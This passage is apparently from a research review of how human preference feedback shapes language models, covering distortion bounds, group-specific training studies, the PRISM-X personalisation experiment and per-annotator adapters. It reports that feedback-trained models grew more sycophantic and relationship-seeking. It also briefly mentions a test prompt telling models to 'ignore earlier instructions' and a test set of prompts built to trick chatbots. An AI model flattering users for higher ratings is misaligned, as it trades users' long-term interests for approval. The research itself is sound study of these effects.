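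Pooling ranks replies by average welfare when each person's departures from the average look like independent draws from one distribution, which is the same for every reply. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the strong feelings are all about one reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average welfare from such comparisons alone, since a comparison gives a mild preference and a desperate need the same weight. Fitting a model to numerical scores would recover it, if people report their satisfaction accurately. Comparisons therefore remove differences in how leniently people score, but also lose information about how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat average welfare as a perfect target either, because it can give control to the people with the most extreme preferences.

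People can also get a result they prefer from a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who favour the encouraging reply pretended to prefer the referral to the cautious reply, the cautious reply's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 and the encouraging reply would win with 0.6. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

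### How much average satisfaction pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the average satisfaction that the best possible model would achieve, divided by the average satisfaction that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and each person compares replies by a personal Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness s, which says how reliably people pick the reply they like better. (Gölz and colleagues write this as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.)

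If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

This is 1.08 when s is 1, about 2.5 when s is 5 and about 5 when s is 10. The limit remains even with unlimited data because choices hardly become more reliable once a preference is strong. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should.

Suppose s = 5 and 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The other 80% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The special reply gives an average satisfaction of 0.20, and each of the others gives 0.08. Yet every reply, including the special one, wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so it is hard to tell from the data which one is special. If the minority shrinks to 19%, the special reply loses slightly more often than it wins, even though it still gives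 more than twice the average satisfaction of any other reply.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the theoretical limit by looking for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in comparisons on average. Without a penalty, the lowest distortion that RLHF and DPO can guarantee is at least about twice that of Nash learning when s is large. With a penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with s.

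Gölz and colleagues obtain the exponential result from a case in which raters mostly compare each of two replies with a third that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model gets those comparisons right but gets the comparison between the first two wrong. The penalty then keeps the assistant from using the third reply, so it has to choose between the first two. Developers like to collect comparisons on the current model's own replies, which should make it less likely that the compared replies differ from those the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared replies match the model's own.

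These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with real preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, with everyone always choosing the coffee they had rated higher, a setting in which the theory gives no guarantee. They then measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. Serving the four coffees at random gave a lower worst-group average, 1.12, because pooled training had raised average satisfaction at the expense of several groups.

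Brodkey and colleagues' own method, which serves different mixes to different groups, reduced the figure to 1.08. The developer must choose the groups in advance and know which group each person belongs to, both in training and in use. Four coffees are also far simpler than the range of replies an assistant can give.

### Keeping raters apart

Other remedies try to undo the pooling. The simplest gives each rater a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A high value means the rater's choices closely follow the shared rewards, and a value of 0 means the rater is guessing. Like Cao and colleagues' method, this assumes that everyone has the same underlying ranking, but Dora's and Felix's rankings differ. If Felix's value is 1, Dora's must be about −0.48 to fit her choices, which treats her as reliably wrong. A method that allows only positive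 values would set hers close to 0 and ignore her.

More complex versions let reliability vary with the topic, or give each person separate rewards. Liu and colleagues describe one that combines information about the rater with features of the reply. It assumes that people differ along a few dimensions and that the developer has information that captures those dimensions. Age and education may not be enough, since demographics did little to help Orlikowski and colleagues predict individual ratings. Even with perfect rewards for each person, the developer still has to decide whether to build a model for each person or combine the rewards into one.

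Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a way to use disagreement without knowing who disagreed. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, and the developer can train the assistant on the low end of the range. They tried this on a dataset in which half the judgments were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the judgments scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Using the low end of the range cut this to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. This approach makes sense if the developer wants to avoid any reply that would score very badly on some judgments. It suits dangerous requests better than career advice, where any useful reply may displease somebody.

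*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group of raters. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group and repeatedly updates the assistant in favour of whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. In a test with GPT-4 simulating the raters, a single reward model trained on both groups fell from 70% to 42% accuracy for one group as the other grew to ten times its size. An assistant trained for the worst-off group beat its starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's.

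The method assumes that the developer knows which judgments came from the same rater and how many groups to look for, and that each rater belongs to only one group. The GPT-4 raters had clearly opposed instructions, so they were probably easier to sort into groups than real people would be.

Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing reward levels between groups, but preference pairs give only the differences between rewards within each group. Suppose Felix and Dora are the two groups and β is 0.1. If the developer sets the average of each person's two rewards to zero, the assistant answers directly half the time. If the developer instead sets both people's reward for the hedged answer to zero, Dora is always worse off and the assistant answers directly 1.7% of the time, as if she had trained it alone. If the reward for the direct answer is set to zero, Felix is always worse off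 and the assistant answers directly 99.98% of the time. All three choices of zero point fit the recorded comparisons equally well.

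## Do models trained on different groups' feedback behave differently?

The formulas for preference training predict that trainers with different preferences will produce different models, but they greatly simplify how real raters behave. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with real ratings by training copies of the same models on feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black raters. The copies differed by a few points out of 100.

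### How the groups rated replies

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. About half lived in the United States and half in Germany. Together they rated 1,761 pairs of one prompt and one reply, and all the prompts concerned gender. An uncensored language model wrote the replies, sometimes after being instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

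Each person rated five randomly drawn items for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three raters per item. Raters of the same item gave different scores about 85% of the time.

Some of this disagreement was linked to the groups the raters belonged to. The table lists the seven clear group differences that remained after the researchers accounted for the raters' other traits.

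| Quality | Groups | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, compared with women | 18% lower |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, compared with women | 20.9% lower |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 27% higher |
| Emotional awareness | Black raters, compared with White raters | 44% higher |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 27.9% higher |
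| Sensitivity | Black raters, compared with White raters | 58% higher |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | 40.6% lower |

These percentages refer to odds, so the differences are smaller than they may look. If a woman has a 30% chance of agreeing that a reply is toxic, an otherwise similar man has about a 26% chance. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% as the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness, but the main text gives it as their figure for sensitivity.) The researchers checked 70 possible differences, and chance alone would probably produce fewer than one as clear as the weakest of these seven. Americans and Germans did not differ clearly on any of the five qualities.

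### What the models learned

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven fairly small, uncensored models. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings per group. For women and men, they used toxicity ratings, and for the other groups, they used ratings of emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware or not.

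Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', or about five more emotionally aware replies in every 100. Models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters'. The researchers report that these effects were consistent across the seven models.

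Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's models. The choice of raters mattered more for emotional awareness, relative to the effect of training. Training on everyone's ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the gap between liberals' and conservatives' models was more than half that.

When groups' models differed in one quality, they did not clearly differ in the other. For example, models trained on women's and men's feedback differed in toxicity but scored similarly on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a group's preferences without unintended changes to its other behavior.

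Their other results make that conclusion less secure. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness did. Training on emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by about 0.146, so the two qualities were closely linked in these models. If the 0.035 gap between the models trained on women's and men's feedback had carried over to emotional awareness in the same proportion as the overall effect, it would have changed emotional awareness by only about 0.01, which this experiment could easily have missed.

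### Why did stricter raters' models score higher?

In all three comparisons, models trained on ratings from the group that judged the original replies more harshly scored better. Conservatives rated the replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them as more emotionally aware than White raters did, but the models trained on liberal and White raters' feedback scored higher on emotional awareness. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and the models trained on men's ratings were more toxic.

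This could be because lenient raters accepted weaker replies as good examples, and the models trained on their feedback then learned from those replies.

Whether this happened depends on how the researchers turned ratings of single replies into preference pairs for DPO. In their supplement, they describe the accepted reply as the one raters scored higher on the quality in question (for toxicity, presumably the one scored as less toxic). They do not explain there how they matched replies or whether the same person gave both ratings in a pair, which would be necessary for leniency to cancel out.

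Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as liberal and White raters would. Conservatives might have found the conservative-trained models more emotionally aware, but the researchers did not ask them. Two human experts checked 50 replies, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs 85% of the time. That supports the scoring in general, but does not show whether conservatives or Black raters would have agreed with it. The evidence that the models differed is therefore stronger than the evidence that one group's models were more emotionally aware.

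### How much could be luck?

Members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, with women and men both at 0.38 (1 would be perfect agreement). Women's feedback, for example, therefore mixed many conflicting opinions. This disagreement within groups fits what Saakyan and colleagues found about leniency, and it may be why the models differed so little.

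The groups also rated partly different items. The 138 Black raters could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so they can't have covered all 1,761 items, and the White raters' sample would have contained many items the Black raters never saw. Some of the difference between the two sets of models could therefore come from the replies instead of the raters. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but all seven models learned from the same assignment, so if one group happened to get more useful replies, that could have pushed all seven in the same direction.

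For each model, the supplement gives one result per version of the training data and mentions no repeat runs. Using seven models gives some protection against run-to-run variation, because random differences would not usually favour the same group every time. Comparing models trained on two random halves of the same group would have helped show how much the results depend on which individuals gave feedback. If models trained on two random sets of women also typically differed by 0.035, the gap between the women's and men's models would mean little.

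Results on a general-knowledge test suggest that gaps of a few points can arise easily. Qwen3-14B, the largest of the seven models, answered 60.3% of questions correctly after training on liberals' ratings and 57.5% after training on conservatives'. Llama-3-8B did better after training on conservatives' ratings, with 55.8% correct compared with 54.2%. Ratings of emotional awareness seem unlikely to have caused either gap. The differences in emotional awareness are more convincing because they were consistent across models.

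### What to do with disagreement

Ali and colleagues also trained models on the whole group's toxicity ratings in five versions, each handling disagreement differently.

| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, including conflicting ones | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each item | 0.229 |
| The majority rating for each item | 0.158 |
| One rater's score for each item | 0.146 |
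| Only items on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement contains useful information, and that removing it makes training less effective. However, the versions also contained different amounts of data. Keeping everything gave 5,475 ratings, while keeping one rating per item gave at most 1,761. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of items, or roughly 260, so the poor result in the last row may simply be due to too few examples.

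Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer, because both give one rating per item. If three people rate an item 5, 5 and 1, the majority rating is 5 and the rounded average is 4. The average reflects some of the third person's objection, and training on averages reduced toxicity considerably more. Nie and colleagues found that a single judgment per pair was enough, but they measured how well reward models predicted raters' choices, not how trained assistants behaved.

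Other technical choices had effects at least as large as the choice between women's and men's feedback. Replacing the five-point scale with a two-point one made the reduction in toxicity 0.044 smaller. The researchers also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model produces several replies to one prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When they trained on both qualities together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020.

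### Mixing two groups' answers

Real groups contain so much internal disagreement that it is hard to see how strongly a consistent preference would affect a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, removed that disagreement by giving each group one fixed answer to every question. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who wrote the survey of RLHF.)

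Their questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center surveys of US adults. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They used each group's most common answer to represent the group. They kept only questions on which the two groups' answers were on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

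The researchers trained on half of these questions, each in 25 wordings, and used the other half to test whether a preference spread to new questions. For each pair of groups, they made eleven training sets, in which one group supplied from 0% to 100% of the answers, in steps of 10 percentage points. They used these sets to train three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B.

Training always began with SFT because the base models could not answer in the required format. They picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Some models stopped after SFT, while others went on to DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. When a model went through several stages, the earlier ones normally used equal numbers of answers from the two groups, and only the last used an uneven mix.

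The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match one group, leaving out answers that match neither:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its training data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats 90% of the time, amplification is 20 percentage points. The score is averaged over the eight uneven mixes, excluding 0% and 100%, and can be at most 25. A model that matched each mix exactly would score 0, and one that always split its answers evenly would score −25.

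The table averages Liu and colleagues' results over the three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, models leaned towards the majority group more strongly than the training mix did in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training path. On new questions, they still leaned towards the group that had supplied more answers, but usually less strongly than the training mix did. Education preferences carried over to new questions least, with some scores close to −20.

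The pattern held in repeat runs with different random seeds. It also held when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions, and when they started from models that had already gone through alignment training.

Part of the amplification arises because the score counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question would be scored as siding with Democrats every time, even though it had reproduced a 70% mix exactly. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, especially after SFT alone, but did not disappear.

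Their alternative score can also exaggerate. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options, the score treats a model that gives that option a 70% probability as fully Democratic, even though 70% is higher than either group's share. The evidence of real amplification is stronger for DPO. Models trained with SFT and DPO on equal numbers of both groups' answers were still about as confident as a model that splits its probability 95 to 5 between two options.

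Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They still learned whose opinions were more common, but their agreement scores roughly followed the training mix.

### Opinions or option numbers?

During training, the options kept their original order and the model answered with a number. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order during testing, the effect of training reversed as well in most cases, so models trained on more Democratic answers agreed less with Democrats. These models seem to have learned which number to give more than which opinion to express. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the training mix, while rewording the instructions changed much less. Ordinary assistant models were also sensitive to the order of the options.

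On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the evangelical answer had a higher number than the other group's answer. A model that had only learned to prefer high numbers might therefore seem to share evangelical opinions on new questions, which makes the results on those questions harder to interpret.

### Can later training undo a preference?

Liu and colleagues next tried to remove preferences that models had already learned. They took eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained them further on different mixes of answers.

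A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers, brought every version back to an even split. DPO on a balanced mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing group to reach an even split. If real trainers have similar effects, the order in which they train a model matters. An assistant that learned from Dora's example answers might remain cautious even if Dora and Felix later supplied equal numbers of comparisons for DPO.

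Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to reverse. When GRPO came last, no mix of answers restored an even split for 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo. When DPO came last, the same was true for 3 versions of Llama and 7 of Qwen, but none of OLMo. This may be partly because these models had gone through two stages of training on the original mix, instead of one, before the corrective stage.

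Another possible reason is that GRPO learns from differences between the rewards of the eight answers it samples for each question. If a model gives the Republican answer all eight times when the target is the Democratic one, every answer receives zero reward, so there is no difference to learn from.

Two models with the same agreement score could also react differently to pressure. The researchers told versions of Llama to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Models with a clear preference after their first stage of training changed their answers on 5% to 7% of the questions where they had agreed with their preferred group, compared with 33% for models that had started out neutral.

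After further training on 40 examples of the opposing group's answers, however, Qwen models switched their answers on 20% of such questions if the later stages of their original training had preserved their first preference, and on 55% if those stages had changed it. A test of a finished model's opinions would not reveal this difference.

### Can a model pass a preference on?

A model's preference might also spread to other models that developers train on its answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models that leaned towards opposing groups. Each of these teacher models answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests that didn't ask for opinions: school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions, and puzzles about which of two things a sentence refers to. The researchers then trained smaller student models on the answers.

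The students picked up a small part of their teachers' preferences. On the opinion questions covered in the teachers' training, the two teachers in a pair differed by 62.8 percentage points on average. Their students differed by 5.6 points for OLMo-2-1B, 3.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On the other opinion questions, the teachers differed by 29.2 points and the students by 1.0 to 3.8. Each student figure averages 45 comparisons, which should cancel out much of the random variation, but the Qwen gaps are small enough that they might still be due to chance.

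The teachers' habit of choosing certain option numbers could explain some of the transfer. On the sentence puzzles, where the answer was always 1 or 2, the two teachers in a pair differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose 1. But preferences also passed to students trained on lettered exam answers or full solutions to mathematics problems, so option numbers can't be the whole explanation.

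### How far survey answers can stand in for trainers

These answers came from a survey, and none of the respondents judged a model's replies. Liu and colleagues also made the groups look more different than they are. They left out every question on which the two groups' most common answers fell on the same side of the scale. On many of the remaining questions, Democrats and Republicans chose each option in nearly the same proportions. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans agree with a statement, the training data shows Democrats always agreeing and Republicans always disagreeing.

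Choosing a numbered survey answer is also very different from giving advice, and the researchers did not test whether a model that sided with one group on survey questions would give users different advice about, say, quitting a job. Scores on eight tests of general ability and three tests of social bias did not change consistently with the mix of opinions.

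## Do models trained by different individuals behave differently?

Comparing groups can't show how a model trained by Dora alone would differ from one trained by Felix alone. The clearest early case of people each training a separate system comes from a video game.

### Nine people teach a bowling agent

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people each train an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) to play the Atari game Bowling. Each trainer first played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The experimenters then reset the agent, and the trainer spent 15 minutes watching it play and signalling how good or bad its moves were. The agent learned to predict this feedback and always chose the move it predicted the trainer would rate highest. It did not learn from the game score, so it learned which moves were good only from the trainer.

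The paper plots a separate learning curve for each trainer, showing the agent's score over the 15 minutes alongside the trainer's own average score. All nine agents at least matched their trainers by the end, and six beat them.

All nine trainers wanted a high score, so any differences between these curves mostly reflect how well they taught. Timing was part of this. The training method assumed that feedback referred to moves made up to four seconds earlier, and trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell. The agents did worse when the researchers tried a version that assumed faster reactions. A trainer who took six seconds to react would have rewarded the wrong moves, even if they judged the bowling well.

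Trainers may also have had different tastes that wouldn't show up in a score. One trainer might reward dramatic spinning shots and another safe straight ones, and their agents could still get the same score. Each trainer also produced only one recorded agent. The researchers attributed the noisy curves to randomness in the training method, so some of the differences between agents probably had nothing to do with the trainers.

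Later work used more trainers but still gave them all the same goal. According to *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), most earlier studies of this kind had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. The *GUIDE* study recruited 50 people to train agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze and play hide-and-seek. Each person gave continuous feedback for ten minutes by moving a mouse over a scale. A model that had learned to imitate that person's feedback then took over for another ten minutes.

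The participants also took tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), which describes the software behind these experiments, reports that trainers' test scores correlated with their agents' performance. This is consistent with trainers differing in teaching skill. In *GUIDE*, the agents also received the game's own reward, such as 10 points for reaching the treasure, so even a trainer with unusual goals would have had trouble teaching an agent to ignore the treasure.

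An assistant giving career advice has no equivalent of the treasure.

### The same people, two years later

PRISM, the feedback dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president, records who gave each rating. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave and then talked to 21 language models. They rated up to four replies to their opening message on a sliding scale, continued with the model they had rated highest, and rated two replies at each later turn. This produced 68,371 ratings.

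In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned for a second study, *PRISM-X*. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had trained models on the 2023 ratings, and asked the people who gave those ratings to try the models.

The two-year gap would matter little if people's preferences were stable. The researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. However, 46.8% made changes when invited to edit their statements. Most edits were fairly small, and the only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

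This is good evidence that people's general ideas about AI stay the same over time, although seeing their old answers probably made participants more likely to agree with them. It is weaker evidence that individual choices stay the same, because Dora could endorse the same statement about honesty and caution for years and still change her mind about which bakery reply she prefers.

### Four models for each person

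Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already gone through Meta's own alignment training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model after DPO on everyone's PRISM feedback.
- The personalised model also learned from everyone's feedback, but with a component that adapted it to each person.
- The prompted model received a written description of the participant and no extra training. Some participants' descriptions covered only demographics, while others included a summary of their past preferences, and the model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

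The personalised model placed ten learned tokens before each conversation. A token is normally a word or part of a word, but these were strings of numbers, adjusted during training at the same time as the model's shared parameters. Dora's ten tokens would influence the model's replies somewhat like an instruction, although nobody could read them.

Participants held four rounds of conversations, about a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them from 0 to 100.

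| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with generic | Same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 |

Training on PRISM feedback clearly made the models more popular, but adapting them to each person added little. The personalised model's lead over the pooled model in first choices was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests), and the two did not clearly differ in the final rankings. The personalised model's ratings were higher by a statistically significant 1.46 points out of 100.

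Technical errors make even that small lead uncertain. Some replies failed to load, most often from the pooled model, and participants rated a model very badly if its first reply failed. The 1.46-point figure includes a statistical adjustment for these failures. The gap was about 0.9 points when Kirk and colleagues instead left out the affected conversations, and about 0.4 when they left out everyone who had seen an error.

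The prompted model's poor result may not apply to current products. Kirk and colleagues tested fairly small models with simple prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models.

### Longer, warmer and more flattering

Part of the trained models' advantage came from length. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. The odds that a participant would choose a reply rose 57% with every extra 100 characters.

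After adjustment for reply length, the pooled model had almost no advantage over the generic one in first choices, while the personalised model kept a small advantage, with 14% higher odds of being chosen. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that personalisation does more than lengthen replies. But in the rankings after full conversations, the personalised and pooled models both had 19% higher odds than the generic model of coming first, after the same adjustment, which gives little reason to attribute the advantage to personalisation.

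GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The two models trained on PRISM feedback scored higher than the other two on sycophancy (by 0.50), relationship-seeking (0.63) and specificity (0.46). Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The PRISM-trained models were also slightly less willing to take a clear position.

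Participants liked the traits that had increased. With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each point of relationship-seeking. If most people reward flattery, replacing Dora with Felix won't remove it from the model, even if they disagree about everything else. The study did not measure whether people benefited from these traits over time, and Kirk and colleagues warn that short-term ratings may encourage behaviour that harms users later.

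### Shared taste or too little data?

Personalisation may have added so little because people mostly reward the same things. Pooled training satisfied most participants nearly as well as personalised training did, although Kirk and colleagues had reason to expect that contributors' conflicting wishes would make it worse.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) offers some support for this. The researchers took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' replies, and had GPT-4o suggest why the visitor had preferred one. This produced 4,469 differently worded reasons, more than 89% of which fit into 21 categories. Clarity appeared among the reasons for 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%.

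However, two people can care about the same qualities and want different amounts of them. The method worded every reason as a wish for more of some quality, and it did not track individual raters across comparisons. The 21 categories include both thoroughness and conciseness, which often conflict. Dora and Felix could always give reasons from the same short list and still disagree about most replies.

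Studies of other material have found clearer divisions. *The Reader is the Metric*, a 2025 paper on AI creative writing, trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences and then grouped the models by the features they relied on. Most general readers fell into one group and most literary critics and other experts into the other, although the method was not given their backgrounds. The readers came from different datasets, so the texts they read may explain some of the division.

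The other explanation for the PRISM-X result is that the personalised model could learn too little about each person. People supplied about 45 ratings each on average, spread over whatever subjects they raised. The model also had little room to store what it learned about them. Everyone's ten tokens were mixtures of the same ten components, so the only information specific to each person was the ten numbers that set how much of each component to use. Half of the training objective also rewarded the model for doing well without knowing who the user was.

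The penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Kirk and colleagues set at β = 0.5, may have further limited the differences. A lower value might have given the personal component more influence, just as it widened the gap between Dora's and Felix's models in the earlier calculation.

Kirk and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the pooled model was already partly personalised. People with different preferences tend to ask different questions. If people who ask about debt usually want caution, and people who ask about launching a business usually want encouragement, a pooled model can learn to answer each kind of question accordingly. Dora and Felix might both be happy with it as long as they asked about different things, but they would still want different answers to the bakery question.

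These results don't show which explanation is right. More ratings per person and a larger personal component would help to distinguish them. So would letting people try a model personalised to someone else, since each participant in PRISM-X tried only their own. The paper also mentions no repeat training runs, so run-to-run variation could account for some of the small gap between the personalised and pooled models.

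### Popularity and difference

People's ratings of their personalised models don't measure how much those models differ, even if the ratings perfectly capture how much people like them. Suppose Dora's model opens with the savings, Felix's opens with the bakery, and each rates their own model 80. Both give 78 to a pooled model that covers the savings and the bakery in one sentence. Personalisation raises each rating by only two points, even though the two personalised models give very different advice.

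Ratings can also differ a lot when behavior barely does. Raters can choose a reply first much more often because it is slightly longer, even if its advice is the same. If Dora is a strict rater, she might give 60 to a model that Felix gives 80, even though it behaves the same way for both of them.

Measuring the trainer effect would require asking Dora's and Felix's models the same questions and comparing the answers. Transcripts of Dora's and Felix's own conversations with the models wouldn't be enough, because people influence the models they talk to. In PRISM-X, when a participant became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to become more flattering too. If Felix's model gave more praise in his conversations than Dora's did in hers, that might be because Felix was more flattering, rather than because of how he trained it.

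PRISM-X measures models' behaviour with trait scores, but it averages those scores over participants to compare types of model. The scores show that training on PRISM feedback made models more sycophantic, but they don't show whether one person's feedback made a model more sycophantic than another's did.

### Can simulated people replace trainers?

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models to simulate different users. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters. Kirk and colleagues tested how well the approach works by having GPT-4o simulate each PRISM participant, using the person's demographics, stated values and description of an ideal AI.

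The simulated users were good at predicting which models would be popular overall, but poor at predicting an individual's favourite. GPT-4o picked a participant's top-ranked model 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants were not perfectly consistent either, ranking their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of cases, though they made both judgments in the same session.

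Simulated users were also much more alike than real ones. They tended to bring up familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while some subjects, including abortion and UK immigration, came up almost only in human conversations. The simulated users strongly favoured whichever model appeared first. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random.

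A simulated Dora and a simulated Felix might therefore train more similar models than the real ones would, unless the researchers wrote instructions that made them disagree. In that case the experiment would measure the effect of the instructions. Newer simulations may do better, since GPT-4o was an older model and the method was simple. Researchers would still need to check them against individual people, not just averages.

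### One adapter per person

A small study, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, May 2026), trained a separate set of parameters for each person who labelled its data. The same four people, called annotators, labelled pairs of sentences in two datasets and explained their choices. In one dataset, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they scored how close two questions were in meaning, from −5 to 5.

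The annotators had recognisable habits. In the first dataset, one wrote the longest explanations, while another used "I" and words like "might" most often and was the most likely to answer that neither relation held. Given a single explanation, a program correctly identified which of the four people had written it 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly found that an ID number helps predict a person's ratings.

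Chen and colleagues then trained a separate adapter for each annotator, on 251 to 300 examples. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behavior without changing its original parameters. They used two small models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, that had already been trained to follow instructions. They first trained each adapter with SFT on the annotator's own labels and explanations. They then used DPO, with that annotator's answer as the preferred reply and another annotator's answer to the same item as the rejected one. The two answers had the same label or nearly the same score, so the model had to learn how the annotator explained a judgment, not just the judgment itself.

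The trained models sounded like their annotators, but in the first dataset this was clear only over many answers. An AI judge given one answer picked the right annotator about 28% to 33% of the time, barely better than guessing. A program given groups of 20 answers assigned the right annotator an average probability of 85% to 92%. Annotators were easier to recognise in the second dataset, where the judge picked the right one from a single answer 51% to 56% of the time.

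If Dora's and Felix's assistants differ only slightly, a user who reads one reply from each may not notice the difference, even though it is consistent over hundreds of conversations.

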